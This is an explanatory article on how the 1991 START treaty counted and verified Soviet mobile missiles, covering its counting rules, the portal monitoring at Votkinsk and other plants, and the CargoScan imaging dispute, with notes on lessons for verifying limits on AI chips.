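# How the START treaty verified mobile missiles, and what its design offers for tracking AI hardware

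## Why mobile missiles were hard to count, and what START limited

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) was an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their long-range nuclear forces. They signed it in Moscow on 31 July 1991, after nine years of negotiation. The Soviet Union broke up that December, and in May 1992 Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine jointly took on its treaty obligations. The treaty entered into force on 5 December 1994 and expired on 5 December 2009. It limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads, counted under the treaty's own rules.

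Most of these weapons were hard to hide. Bombers need long runways, missile submarines need shipyards and ports, and most intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometres) stood in concrete silos. Two types of Soviet ICBM were easier to hide because they travelled by road and by rail. To count them, the negotiators created a special set of measures that tracked each missile from the factory gate to its destruction.

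Writers on possible agreements about artificial intelligence look to this case because AI chips pose a similar counting problem. These specialised processors, which train and run large AI models, also come from a small number of factories, and their owners can move them afterwards. A government that wanted to verify a limit on another country's chips would have to count objects that are far smaller and far more numerous than missiles.

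### What satellites could count

Each side did most of its checking from outside the other's territory, using photographic satellites, radars, and antennas that pick up signals from missile tests. Arms control treaties call these tools national technical means. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study for the US Congress, quotes a Soviet general who put the resolution of his country's satellites at 20 to 30 centimetres. A missile vehicle is many times larger than that, so image resolution was not the main difficulty.

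Mobile missiles were hard to count because analysts could not always tell whether two sightings were of the same launcher. Two satellite pictures of a mobile launcher, taken a week and 100 kilometres apart, may show one launcher or two. An empty shelter may mean that the launcher is out on exercise or that there never was one. Silos are easier to count because they take months to dig and do not move. An analyst who sees a silo in pictures from March and June knows it is the same one, so the count improves over many satellite passes. Earlier US-Soviet agreements, the SALT accords of the 1970s, relied on this. They limited launchers rather than missiles, because one silo was a fair sign of one missile.

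A treaty also could not require the owner to keep every launcher in view all the time. Mobile missiles are meant to survive a surprise attack because the enemy does not know where they are, so constant exposure would have defeated their purpose. START banned concealment that would impede verification, but it exempted cover and concealment at missile bases and deployment areas, along with shelters against the weather. Verifiers therefore had to work out how many mobile missiles existed without always knowing where each one was.

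A complete ban on mobile missiles would have been easier to verify than a limit. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, point out that a single sighting of a banned weapon is clear evidence of a violation. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was a ban of this kind. Under a numerical limit, a sighting proves very little, because the missile may be one of the permitted ones. Legal missiles also come with crews, depots and repair shops, which could serve illegal missiles of the same type. The Office of Technology Assessment described a scheme called "hot bunking", in which extra launchers take turns at a legitimate base so that no photograph ever shows too many. For monitoring purposes alone, it thought banning either road-mobile or rail-mobile missiles was preferable to limiting them. START permitted both types in limited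 numbers, so inspectors needed a way to tell one missile from another, and the treaty used a serial number on each missile for this purpose.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) shows how much harder it was to count missiles on vehicles than missiles in silos. US intelligence could count deployed silo missiles with "virtual certainty". The intelligence agencies believed they could "adequately" monitor the number of deployed mobile missiles, but the committee called their overall ability to monitor mobile missiles in storage "questionable". Stored missiles are harder to count because they need little more than a large shed, whereas a deployed missile has a launcher, a crew and a base around it.

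### Missile, canister and launcher

The SS-25, which the Soviets called the RS-12M, carried one warhead and travelled by road. The SS-24, their RS-22, carried ten and was deployed both on trains and in silos. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced an unclassified figure of 240 Soviet mobile ICBMs at the start of 1990, out of 1,373 ICBMs in all. The United States considered mobile missiles but never deployed any, so in practice the rules applied mainly to the Soviet Union and later to its successors.

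For both types, the treaty had to distinguish the missile, its launch canister and its launcher. The missile is the rocket with its warheads. The launch canister is a sealed tube that holds the assembled missile in storage, in transit and at launch. The launcher is the machine that raises the tube and fires the missile, together with the truck chassis or railcar underneath. The treaty's annex of definitions, the State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, divides ICBMs into deployed and non-deployed. A deployed ICBM is one that a deployed launcher contains "or is considered to" contain. Any other ICBM is non-deployed.

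The word "considered" did a good deal of work, because an observer can rarely see inside a tube or a launcher. Article III of the treaty, in the State Department's *START Treaty*, replaced observation with presumption:

- Each deployed launcher counts as holding one missile, even if it is empty at the time.
- A missile that a crew has taken off its launcher, but kept at the base, still counts as being on that launcher until another missile replaces it. Otherwise the same missile would appear in the books twice.
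- A canister counts as holding a missile from the moment it first leaves the plant that loaded it until the missile has been launched or removed for elimination.

Under the canister rule, a canister counted as a missile unless its owner could show otherwise. The US government's commentary on the treaty, preserved by the Federation of American Scientists as *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, traces the rule to Soviet negotiators, who insisted throughout that the canister was an inseparable part of the missile. The rule suited verification fairly well, but the commentary acknowledges a gap. Canisters holding inert training models did not count, even though they look the same in satellite images as canisters holding real missiles. If a canister turned up at an undeclared site, its owner would be expected to resolve the question of what it held, perhaps by offering a visit.

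### The limits, and why they covered missiles in storage

Three ceilings applied specifically to mobile ICBMs.

| What the treaty counted | Ceiling for each side | Rail-mobile share, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed mobile ICBMs | 1,100 | no separate limit |
| Non-deployed ICBMs for mobile launchers | 250 | 125 |
| Non-deployed mobile launchers | 110 | 18 |

The first ceiling allowed each side 1,100 warheads on mobile missiles, counting one for each SS-25 and ten for each SS-24. A side could reach it with 1,100 road-mobile SS-25s, 110 rail-mobile SS-24s, or a mixture. Neither side was above the ceiling when the treaty was signed, so it limited growth but required no cuts.

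The other two ceilings are more unusual. START set no overall limit on spare missiles for silos or submarines, but it limited spare mobile missiles because their canisters made them nearly ready to use. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that a missile that arrives in a self-sufficient tube needs only small, simple launch facilities, so stored missiles are worth counting as well as deployed ones.

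The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes two dangers that concerned American analysts. The first was reload. An enemy can strike a silo because its position is known, but a mobile launcher might survive after its first shot, drive to a hidden stock of missiles and fire again. The second was breakout, in which a country keeps to the limits for a time, then exceeds them by rapidly adding stored missiles to its deployed force.

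Spare missiles and spare launchers contribute differently to these dangers. The largest permitted stock of spare missiles, 125 for rail and 125 for road, could have carried 1,250 + 125 = 1,375 warheads, more than the whole deployed mobile force was allowed. But missiles need launchers, and the 110 spare launchers allowed, 18 on rails and 92 on roads, could have put at most 180 + 92 = 272 extra warheads into the field at once. The other spare missiles could only have been reloads. Even 272 is a generous estimate, since the 110 included launchers at test ranges and up to 40 at training sites.

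The treaty also slowed reloading. It banned "rapid reload", which for a mobile launcher meant loading a new missile in under four hours. The maintenance facility of a mobile missile base could hold no more than two spare missiles of each type, and larger stores had to be at least 100 kilometres from where that type was deployed, except for two existing Soviet depots. Breakout was still possible, but the treaty limited how large a breakout from declared stocks could be. A country that wanted a larger one would have had to hide missiles beforehand.

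According to the commentary in the Federation of American Scientists archive, the limit of 250 spare mobile missiles was also the only provision of START that required anyone to destroy a ballistic missile. A country could keep a missile it took out of a silo, but if withdrawing mobile missiles pushed its spares over 250, it had to eliminate the excess.

### The account behind the system

The counting rules amount to a stock account of the kind a warehouse keeps. A mobile missile enters the books when it first leaves the production plant. It leaves them when it is fired or eliminated. Loading it onto a launcher moves it from the non-deployed to the deployed column and does not change the total. So, apart from a handful of museum pieces:

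**present stock = baseline + produced − launched − eliminated**

The baseline is the stock the owner declares at the start. Suppose a country declares 300 mobile missiles. Over the next five years it builds 40 more, fires 12 in tests, and destroys 48. The stock should then be 300 + 40 − 12 − 48 = 280. If 220 of these are on launchers, the other 60 must be in storage, and an inspector who finds a 61st there has found either a violation or an error in the records.

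Different measures checked different terms.

| Term | Main checks |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The initial exchange of data, then one inspection at each declared facility |
| Produced | A permanent foreign watch at the exits of the final assembly plants |
| Launched | Notices of flight tests, remote observation, and the radio data that missiles broadcast in flight |
| Eliminated | Fixed destruction procedures, with inspectors or satellites able to confirm the result |
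| Present stock | Serial numbers read at inspections, reports of movements, and launchers displayed to satellites |

Production, launches and eliminations happened after the treaty took effect, at places the other side knew about, and a cheat would have had to falsify them again for each missile. The baseline, by contrast, included every missile the Soviet Union had built and kept before inspectors were stationed at the factory. The United States had estimated production in those years from satellite pictures. The Congressional Research Service gives two reasons why these estimates were uncertain: the satellites could not watch a plant all the time, and with so much traffic around it, analysts struggled to tell vehicles carrying missiles limited by the treaty from vehicles carrying something else. Soviet plants were building dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s, so small errors had time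 to accumulate.

An error in the baseline also carries through to every later count. Suppose the country in the example had 330 missiles at the start and hid 30. Monitors who recorded every later event perfectly would count 280 missiles, when the true figure was 310. Five years later, the count would still be 30 too low, and nothing in the records would reveal the error. The initial inspections could not correct it, because inspectors visited only facilities that the owner had declared. They could confirm that declared missiles were present, but they could not rule out undeclared missiles elsewhere. The Director of Central Intelligence told the Senate in 1992 that the United States could "neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet figures for non-deployed missiles.

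The other measures could make a hidden stock of missiles hard to use. If an undeclared missile came to a declared base for repair or training, inspectors might find that its serial number was not on their list. A missile that stayed hidden aged without proper maintenance, and the Congressional Research Service judged that by the end of START's 15 years this had removed much of the concern about any missiles concealed before 1994. The risk from hidden missiles was therefore greatest in the treaty's first years.

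### How much certainty was enough

In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification, which was also meant to catch smaller violations that called for a political response. The Congressional Research Service found, however, that the two standards were similar in testimony before the Senate.

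Both depend on a judgment about how many hidden missiles would matter. An Arms Control Association article, *Verifying START*, argued that the two sides would keep such large forces under the treaty that only large-scale cheating could be significant, and that it would be easy to detect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff took a similar view and saw little military incentive to cheat. But when the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the treaty, the Joint Chiefs declined to say how many covertly deployed missiles would be militarily significant. The committee wrote that it would have preferred the Joint Chiefs to name the types and levels of cheating that mattered, ideally before the intelligence agencies published their scenarios.

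## How the monitored factory gate worked

A mobile missile entered the stock account when it first left the plant that made it, so START counted missiles at the plant's exit. Each side could station a resident team outside the other's missile plants to check everything large enough to hold a missile. This was formally called "perimeter and portal continuous monitoring". The rules for it are in the US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* and its annexes.

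The arrangement covered three plants. The US government's commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* lists Votkinsk in Russia and Pavlograd in Ukraine, where workers finished Soviet mobile missiles, and Promontory in Utah, where workers assembled the first stage of the American Peacekeeper. The Peacekeeper was kept in silos, but the treaty counted its production as if it were mobile.

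### Fence, portal and exits

The host (the country that owned the plant) set the plant's boundary and had to build and maintain a fence along it. The other side's monitors could install their equipment in a strip outside the fence, and the two governments had to agree on the strip's limits. To move the fence later, the host had to give notice, agree on new limits, let monitoring continue during the work and pay for moving the equipment.

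The host could run the plant as it liked, but the protocol restricted the ways out.

| Way out | Number allowed | What could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Portal | One, with at most one rail line | Anything, including every load large enough to hold a missile |
| Other road exits | Two | Vehicles too small to hold a missile |
| Personnel exits | Four, each at most one metre wide | People and small objects |
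| Other rail exits | None | – |

Monitors did not need to measure anything at the personnel exits, because a missile would not fit through them. At the two road exits they measured vehicles and sent any large one to the portal.

Further rules dealt with routes under and over the fence. No waterway, open tunnel or open culvert could cross the monitored strip. Blocked tunnels and culverts could stay, but monitors could examine them. The host had to tell monitors before putting up a crane within 20 metres of the strip and before an aircraft landed inside the plant, or immediately after an emergency landing. According to the commentary, these restrictions were meant to reduce ambiguity. A crane beside the fence might be there to mend a roof or to lift a canister over the fence, and advance notice gave monitors time to go and watch.

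A team of up to 30 monitors lived at each site. They could go anywhere on the strip at any time, but had no right of access beyond the fence. The host had to keep an escort on duty around the clock and supply a vehicle promptly.

The two sides planned different ways to watch the fence. According to the US State Department's *Annex 9 Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment*, the Soviet team at Promontory could attach sensor cable to the fence, in lengths of up to 500 metres, to detect a possible breach and show its position. The American system used video cameras that detected motion. American monitors could also seal a road exit when there was no traffic and watch it from their operations centre at the portal.

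Several rules protected the host from spying. The cameras had a fixed field of view that both sides had to agree on. The monitors' radios worked on a single approved frequency, which escorts could check at any time. Escorts could watch the monitors install, test and repair their equipment but could not interfere. When monitors wanted a photograph of something doubtful, an escort took it with an instant camera, and each side kept a print.

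### How large was large enough

Monitors did not search all the ordinary traffic leaving the plants. They measured each load and examined further only those large enough to hold a missile. The size threshold therefore determined how much of the traffic they examined closely, and the negotiators defined it with some care.

Soviet mobile missiles left the plant whole, inside their launch canisters. A canister is larger than the missile in it, so if the threshold had been the canister's full size, the plant could have shipped a bare missile in a slightly smaller box. To prevent this, Paragraph 24 of the protocol's Section VI set the threshold at 90 percent of the length and 90 percent of the diameter of the shortest canister that could carry an assembled missile without its front section, which holds the warheads. The commentary confirms that the reduction was meant to catch a missile outside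 its canister. The original threshold was based on the SS-25's canister. The SS-24 travelled in a shorter one, but according to the commentary, the 90 percent rule covered both types.

The American Peacekeeper, by contrast, left Promontory in stages, so Soviet monitors looked for first stages, and the threshold was the actual size of a first stage. The US State Department's *Annex 12 Size Criteria to Be Used During Inspections and Continuous Monitoring* lists the figures as the two sides later amended them.

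| Check | Missile that set the figure | Length (metres) | Diameter (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exits, Soviet plants | RS-12M Variant 2, a later missile in the SS-25 line | 17.46 | 1.76 |
| All exits, Promontory | Peacekeeper | 8.4 | 2.3 |
| Special motor checks, Soviet side | SS-24 | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| Special motor checks, US side | Peacekeeper | 8.2 | 2.2 |

The first row implies a shipping canister about 19.4 metres long (17.46 ÷ 0.9) and just under two metres across.

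A load counted as large enough only if every measured dimension was at least 97 percent of the specified figure. A truck with a load space 16 metres long, 2.5 metres wide and 2.5 metres high could leave a Soviet plant unopened because it was too short, as could a pipe 20 metres long and one metre across because it was too thin. A monitor and an escort both signed each recorded measurement, and results within three percent of the declared data were acceptable.

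Screening by size kept the work manageable for 30 people and let most of the plant's shipments leave without foreign inspection. It worked because few ordinary loads are as large as an assembled missile. However, a missile could be shipped in pieces. An SS-25's first-stage motor is only about 7.4 metres long, less than half the threshold at the Soviet plants, so monitors would normally have let a truck carrying one pass. START addressed this with a separate rule on rocket motors, described below.

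### A vehicle leaves the plant

If a railcar carrying a canister is due at the portal of a Soviet plant at noon, the US State Department's *Annex 5 Procedures for Continuous Monitoring* requires an escort to tell the monitors by 11:30 that a large load is coming, when it will arrive and whether it contains a missile. If it does, the escort states the number and type in writing. A railcar may carry several missiles, but each canister may hold only one, so the number of canisters gives the number of missiles. The host must make its declaration before anyone measures or opens anything, so if monitors then find a missile in a load declared free of them, the host cannot easily call the false declaration an oversight.

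An approaching railcar sets off a sensor, such as an infrared beam across the track. Traffic lights and a barrier control its passage through the screening area, where more infrared beams help monitors judge its length and cameras film it against a fixed measuring rod. Monitors watch on screens in the operations centre and can also measure the railcar by hand. If it is too small to hold a missile, it continues through. The monitors can stop any vehicle that is large enough, and the next step then depends on the declaration.

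**If the escort had declared a missile**, monitors looked inside the railcar and examined the canister from the outside. They measured it at points the escort chose, to confirm that it was the right size for the declared type, and could also read its serial number. The inspection then ended without anyone opening the canister. The rule was stricter for a missile packed in an ordinary container instead of a launch canister. Monitors could look into the container, and if they could not identify it, the escort had to take the missile out.

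**If the escort has declared that there is no missile**, the escort has to demonstrate this to the monitors' satisfaction, but may choose how. For a vehicle there were three methods:

- Monitors measured the load space or its doors. If a missile could not fit inside or get through the doors, the check was over.
- Monitors weighed the vehicle. If it was too light to be carrying a missile, the check was over.
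- Monitors looked inside, from a place where they could see the whole interior.

The host could start with the least revealing method, but had to use another if the result did not rule out a missile. A vehicle large enough to hold a missile had to be weighed or opened to view, and one that was also heavy enough had to be opened to view. If the monitors then saw a container, a canister or a covered object, the procedure began again for that object. For a launch canister, the escort had to remove the contents, arrange for an image of the inside, or take off at least one end cap so that monitors could see in. Imaging required six months' notice if the equipment was not already in place, and neither side's equipment list included an imaging device, according to the commentary on the annexes, also in the Federation of American Scientists archive.

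Scales were a minor part of the system. The host supplied them and decided whether to use them. They stood only at the portal and weighed only road vehicles.

The procedure's weakness was that monitors who failed to maintain their equipment could lose the right to a convincing answer. If the escort chose a method and the monitors' equipment for it was missing or broken through no fault of the host, the host could refuse to offer another method. Monitors who still had doubts could ask for an explanation and photographs, and they recorded any unresolved questions in their written report.

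Having a single rail line also meant that a railcar might have to go out through the portal to turn round. The two governments later agreed to let such railcars out without inspection, provided the host gave 30 minutes' notice, two monitors stayed with the railcar until it was back inside, and nobody unloaded it on the way.

### Why an "empty" canister got the closer look

Monitors could look inside a canister declared empty but not one declared to hold a missile. This was because START limited the number of missiles, and a false declaration would help a cheat only if it made the count too low.

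| Declared | Actually in the canister | Effect on the count | Would the check reveal a false declaration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | Missile | Correct | – |
| Missile | Nothing | One too high | No |
| No missile | Nothing | Correct | – |
| No missile | Missile | One too low | Yes |

The only false declaration that monitors would miss is the one in the second row, an empty canister declared as a full one, and it hurts the country that makes it. A canister declared full when it left the plant continued to count as a missile, so an empty one with a missile's serial number would have used up one of the 250 places for spare mobile missiles without giving the country a weapon. The country also couldn't have gained by putting a hidden missile in the canister later, because that missile would then have been included in the count.

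The fourth row describes the lie that would have benefited the host, by letting a missile leave the plant uncounted. For this case, the protocol put the burden of proof on the host and let monitors see inside the canister. The same rule covered training models, which did not count as missiles. A canister holding a training model was declared at the portal to contain no missile, so the host had to show what was in it.

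The arrangement also suited Soviet secrecy. The commentary on the treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists archive describes the canister rules as a compromise between the Soviet principle that canister and missile were inseparable and the American wish for effective verification. At the portal, monitors learned the canister's type, serial number and outer dimensions. They could match those dimensions to a particular missile because each side had to exhibit its missile types separately. For the SS-25 and SS-24, the exhibition included an assembled missile outside its canister, together with a canister of the same type.

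Inspectors could not tell from an unopened canister whether the missile inside matched the one at the exhibition. An altered missile that fitted the same canister would have passed through the portal as an ordinary SS-25. The count would still have been correct, since it was still one missile, but the same check would be a poor way to verify a limit on a missile's performance.

A host could have used a false label to lower the count only by sending out a mobile missile as a silo or submarine missile, whose spares were unlimited. Neither side was making silo or submarine missiles of that size at a monitored plant when they signed the treaty. A host that planned to start making them had to give 180 days' notice before the first one left, and the two sides then had to agree on additional checks.

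### The rule on motors and nozzles

The size threshold meant that a plant could still have shipped missiles in pieces for assembly elsewhere. Article IV of the treaty, in the State Department text, made this harder by restricting where the largest piece could be.

The first stage of a mobile missile is a solid rocket motor, a casing packed with propellant, with a nozzle at the lower end to direct the exhaust. START allowed first-stage motors without nozzles only at places that produced, stored or tested them and at the plants that assembled mobile missiles. They could be moved between these places, since one factory might make motors for another. Motors with nozzles attached were allowed only at the missile assembly plants and motor test sites. Each side had to list all these locations in the treaty's database.

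A bare motor on a train could therefore be travelling legally between permitted sites, but a motor with a nozzle could not. This rule gave a system of numerical limits the advantage of a ban, since one sighting was enough to prove a violation. It also meant that a secret assembly hall could not bring in nearly finished first stages from a legal plant without risking detection on the way, so the hall would have had to fit the nozzles itself as well as join the stages.

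As a further check, monitors could send a vehicle to the portal up to five times a year and inspect it there, if it was too small for a whole missile but large enough for a first-stage motor with its nozzle. This applied only to plants that made mobile missiles with several warheads, so it covered Pavlograd, which made the SS-24, but not Votkinsk, which made the single-warhead SS-25. According to the commentary, the limit of five was a total for all such plants together. A hidden SS-24 would have added ten times as many warheads as a hidden SS-25, which may explain why the checks were limited to plants making multiple-warhead missiles.

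Five random checks a year would not have caught much. Suppose 500 vehicles of the relevant size left the plant in a year and 20 carried forbidden motors. Five random checks would have had about an 18 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.96⁵). Monitors could improve those odds by picking vehicles that looked suspicious, and a cheat could not know which ones they would pick. The commentary describes the aim as deterrence, which seems a fair account of what five checks a year could achieve.

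### What monitors could not see from the gate

The US State Department's *Definitions Annex* describes continuous monitoring as the inspection of containers, canisters and vehicles leaving a plant. Monitors could not see into the assembly halls or count missiles under construction, so a plant could in principle have built more than the declared programme needed and kept the surplus inside. The gate could not prevent such a stockpile, but to use it, the owner would have had to bring the missiles out through one portal with one rail line, which would have alerted the monitors there.

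The procedures also did not cover what went into the plant. A missile returned for repair would later leave a second time, and a tally of departures would have counted it twice. Monitors needed the serial numbers to tell a returned missile from a new one.

The protocol allowed monitored gates only at plants on the treaty's list. A government could have avoided them by secretly building a complete second production line. Finding such a line would have depended on satellites and other intelligence, with some help from inspections at a few named suspect sites. Monitors also had to leave a listed plant within a year after the host announced that it had stopped making mobile missiles there, and occasional inspections took their place.

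Monitoring at the gate also began too late to cover most of the Soviet mobile force. START's right to monitor began in January 1995, 30 days after the treaty entered into force. American monitors had been at Votkinsk since 1988 under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but they had no such early access to Pavlograd. Any missile that had left a plant before monitors arrived was part of the baseline figure, and monitoring the gate could not make that figure more certain.

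## The monitors at Votkinsk, 1988 to 2009

American monitors moved to Votkinsk in July 1988, six and a half years before START gave them a right to be there. They came under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty by May 1991, 1,846 of them Soviet, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. One of NATO's main worries had been the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres.

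### A banned missile and its legal lookalike

The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20, which the INF treaty banned, and it went on assembling the SS-25, whose range was too long for the treaty to cover. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the US agency that ran the inspections, the two missiles had similar first stages, their canisters were close in size and weight, and they left the plant in similar railcars. So an observer outside the fence could not easily tell a legal shipment from a banned one.

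The difference between the missiles was inside the canister, where the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-25's second stage was 3.07 metres long, and the SS-20's was 2.87 metres. Monitors therefore needed to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a sealed canister. Soviet negotiators proposed letting them use sensors and an imaging device on the railcars, and the treaty included this right. The treaty also let American inspectors choose a missile up to eight times a year and look at it with the end cap off its canister.

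Eight openings a year would have deterred large-scale cheating better than small-scale cheating. If the plant had shipped 40 missiles in a year and five were SS-20s, eight random openings would have had about a 69 percent chance of finding at least one SS-20. With only one SS-20 among the 40, the chance would have been 20 percent. The US government did not regard its monitoring as fully operational until it had an imager, because an imager could check every missile.

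### Setting up the post

Votkinsk was a closed city of about 100,000 people, some 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. An advance party of five Americans arrived on 21 June 1988, and another 19 joined them on 2 July. From their first day, they patrolled the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter and checked the vehicles that came out. The equipment took much longer to put in place, according to the dates in Harahan's history.

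| Date | Stage reached at Votkinsk |
|---|---|
| July 1988 | Patrols and measurements by hand |
| September 1988 | Full contractor staff on site |
| January 1989 | Ten cargo flights of equipment and furnishings; operations centre in place |
| April 1989 | Monitors in permanent housing |
| June 1989 | Traffic gates, cameras and infrared vehicle sensors in use |
| January 1990 | X-ray imager installed and tested |
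| End of March 1990 | Imager in regular use |

Basic monitoring took a day to start, the vehicle sensors took about 11 months, and imaging took almost 21 months. Every item had to pass through Moscow, appear on an official list and travel on to the Urals. Soviet engineers also had to lay the foundations and put up the buildings.

The INF treaty allowed 30 resident monitors. The On-Site Inspection Agency, which the Pentagon had created for the treaty in January 1988, supplied the site commander, a deputy and a few treaty specialists. Hughes Technical Services, a contractor, filled up to 23 of the places under a $1.8 million contract. Its staff included electronics technicians, Russian linguists, medical staff and cooks. In the first summer, the team of about 25 kept a duty officer and three inspectors on watch at a time. A nurse who joined in 1991 recalled also working 12-hour shifts at the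 monitoring screens several times a week.

Votkinsk accounted for a small part of the cost of American work under the INF treaty. Early estimates for all of that work, including inspections elsewhere and escorts for Soviet inspectors, were up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. Willford (1997) records in *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* that the agency grew from 40 people in February 1988 to 241 at the end of 1990, while it worked almost entirely on this treaty.

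### The CargoScan dispute

The X-ray imager was sold under the name CargoScan. A cable pulled a railcar through a building, between an X-ray source and a detector, and the inspectors used the image to measure the missile's second stage. In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum that covered, among other things, how to install and use the system. American experts tested it the following January and declared it ready.

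Soviet officials disagreed. In late February they raised concerns about the storage of images on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Justin Lifflander, an American inspector who was there, writes in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that they also worried about what powerful X-rays might do to the missile's solid fuel and reveal about its design. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and the new memorandum already authorised the system.

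On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The inspectors measured it by hand and Peterson asked for a scan. The Soviet side refused because it had not accepted that CargoScan was ready. Both sides agreed to put the railcar in a building inside the American compound and watch it together while their governments talked.

According to Lifflander's account in The Moscow Times, the Soviet guards carried rifles, never pointed them at anyone, and put them on the floor while the group waited. This contradicts American newspaper columnists, who claimed after the incident that the guards had drawn pistols on the inspectors. The Soviet Defence Ministry fined the plant's managers for late deliveries. The managers put the cost of the delay at $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would contribute.

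On 9 March Soviet officials announced that the railcar was leaving. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its right to an image, ordered photographs and asked them to open the canister. They opened it, and the inspectors saw by torchlight that the missile had three stages, which suggested it was an SS-25. It left without a scan. Harahan records that two more railcars with missiles left later that day after inspectors had checked them only by hand. The Americans had much weaker evidence of what was inside those two.

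The US Secretary of State, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze. Teams from Washington and Moscow then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the equipment and procedures. The changes met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could establish under the memorandum, and the system was scanning missiles by the end of March.

Accounts differ on how seriously the United States took the episode. Lifflander recalls that it called the refusal an "ambiguity" and not a violation, but a presidential report of March 1993 listed the refusal among Soviet violations of the INF treaty. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, reviews the six violations on that list, finds none of them militarily significant, and attributes them mostly to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. That seems a fair judgment of the CargoScan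 case, because a government that wanted to smuggle out an SS-20 is unlikely to have done it in the week when senior officials in both capitals were arguing about the gate.

The INF treaty granted a right to use a machine before the two sides had agreed on how to run it, so the host could delay its use by disputing the details. Hafemeister attributes START's length, 280 pages plus many supporting documents, to procedural problems of this kind under INF.

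Another dispute over imaging began in December 1993, when Votkinsk shipped what Russia declared to be a training model of a new silo-based missile, the RS-12M Variant 2. *Confirmation of Russian Violation and Circumvention of the INF Treaty* (Schneider, 2014) quotes US compliance reports on the case. Russia did not let the monitors use all their INF procedures, and the United States concluded that this broke several provisions of the treaty. For a time, missiles left the plant under an interim arrangement that gave the monitors less than their full rights. The eventual settlement replaced the right to image a canister's contents with "selective imaging".

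Schneider, a severe critic of Russia's treaty record, calls this an amendment made without the Senate's consent. The concession may have weakened verification only slightly, since an image of the second stage alone could have distinguished the two missiles. CargoScan had by then been running for over three years, which suggests that Russia's objection to X-rays was about more than safety.

### Two treaties at one gate

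INF monitoring continued without a break through the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991. START monitoring began in January 1995, and the two ran side by side at Votkinsk until the INF inspection rights ended on 31 May 2001. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) had by then taken over the On-Site Inspection Agency's work, and its 2007 fact sheet, *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, describes the main differences between INF and START monitoring.

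| | INF treaty | START |
|---|---|---|
| Years at Votkinsk | 1988–2001 | 1995–2009 |
| What monitors had to establish | That no banned type was leaving | How many mobile missiles were leaving |
| Checks on a declared missile | Measurement, X-ray image, up to eight canisters opened a year | Measurement, visual check of the canister, record of the serial number |

START gave monitors no right to image a declared missile, but they did not need images to count missiles. The INF treaty set no limit on SS-25s, so their number did not matter, but a single SS-20 in an SS-25's canister would have violated the treaty.

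The INF ban had no end date, but the right to inspect under it expired. From June 2001, the monitors at Votkinsk could still count missiles but could no longer look inside the canisters to check for banned types.

### Five months at Pavlograd

START monitoring at Pavlograd, the Ukrainian plant that had made the SS-24, stopped on 31 May 1995, five months after it began. The United States and Ukraine had agreed to make Pavlograd a "suspect site", according to FAS's 1997 fact sheet *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Inspectable Sites in the Former Soviet Union*. Inspectors no longer lived at the gate, but they could visit from time to time to confirm that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles or their first stages.

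Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons before START took effect, so it had no arsenal of its own to build new SS-24s for. Monitors stationed permanently at the exits would have had little to count. The change also ended START's special checks for large rocket motors in the former Soviet Union.

### Reciprocity and the Utah plants

Nearly every right in the INF treaty was reciprocal, so the United States had to accept Soviet monitors even though it was not making any missile that resembled a banned one. The treaty allowed the monitors at a former production plant, and the United States chose Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until June 1987.

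Magna was a busy private factory where, according to Harahan, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week, or roughly 21,000 to 26,000 a year. The first 22 Soviet monitors arrived on 2 July 1988 and started work on 5 July, after the American holiday. They could observe every departing vehicle and inspect any large enough to hold a Pershing II first stage, which at first meant a load 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. Many ordinary trucks can carry something that size, so the monitors probably had more loads to measure than they would have under START's much larger thresholds.

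The arrangement was reciprocal, but the two sides did not have to use the same equipment. The Soviet side decided against an imager at Magna, and the Americans decided against weighing scales at Votkinsk. The Soviet monitors had a new $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and tennis court in a nearby suburb, while the Americans lived in a compound of about one hectare beside the missile plant. The Americans had to ask a day ahead to leave the compound and take an escort. Each side watched how the other treated its monitors. Soviet officials raised the subject so frequently that the American commanders at Votkinsk often flew to Magna between tours to see the conditions for themselves.

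START also gave Russia the right to monitor a second Utah plant, Thiokol's at Promontory, because the treaty counted the silo-based Peacekeeper as a mobile missile. The right ended on 27 April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that Peacekeeper production had stopped. DTRA writes that the Russian post "was to be" at Promontory, which suggests that Russia never opened it.

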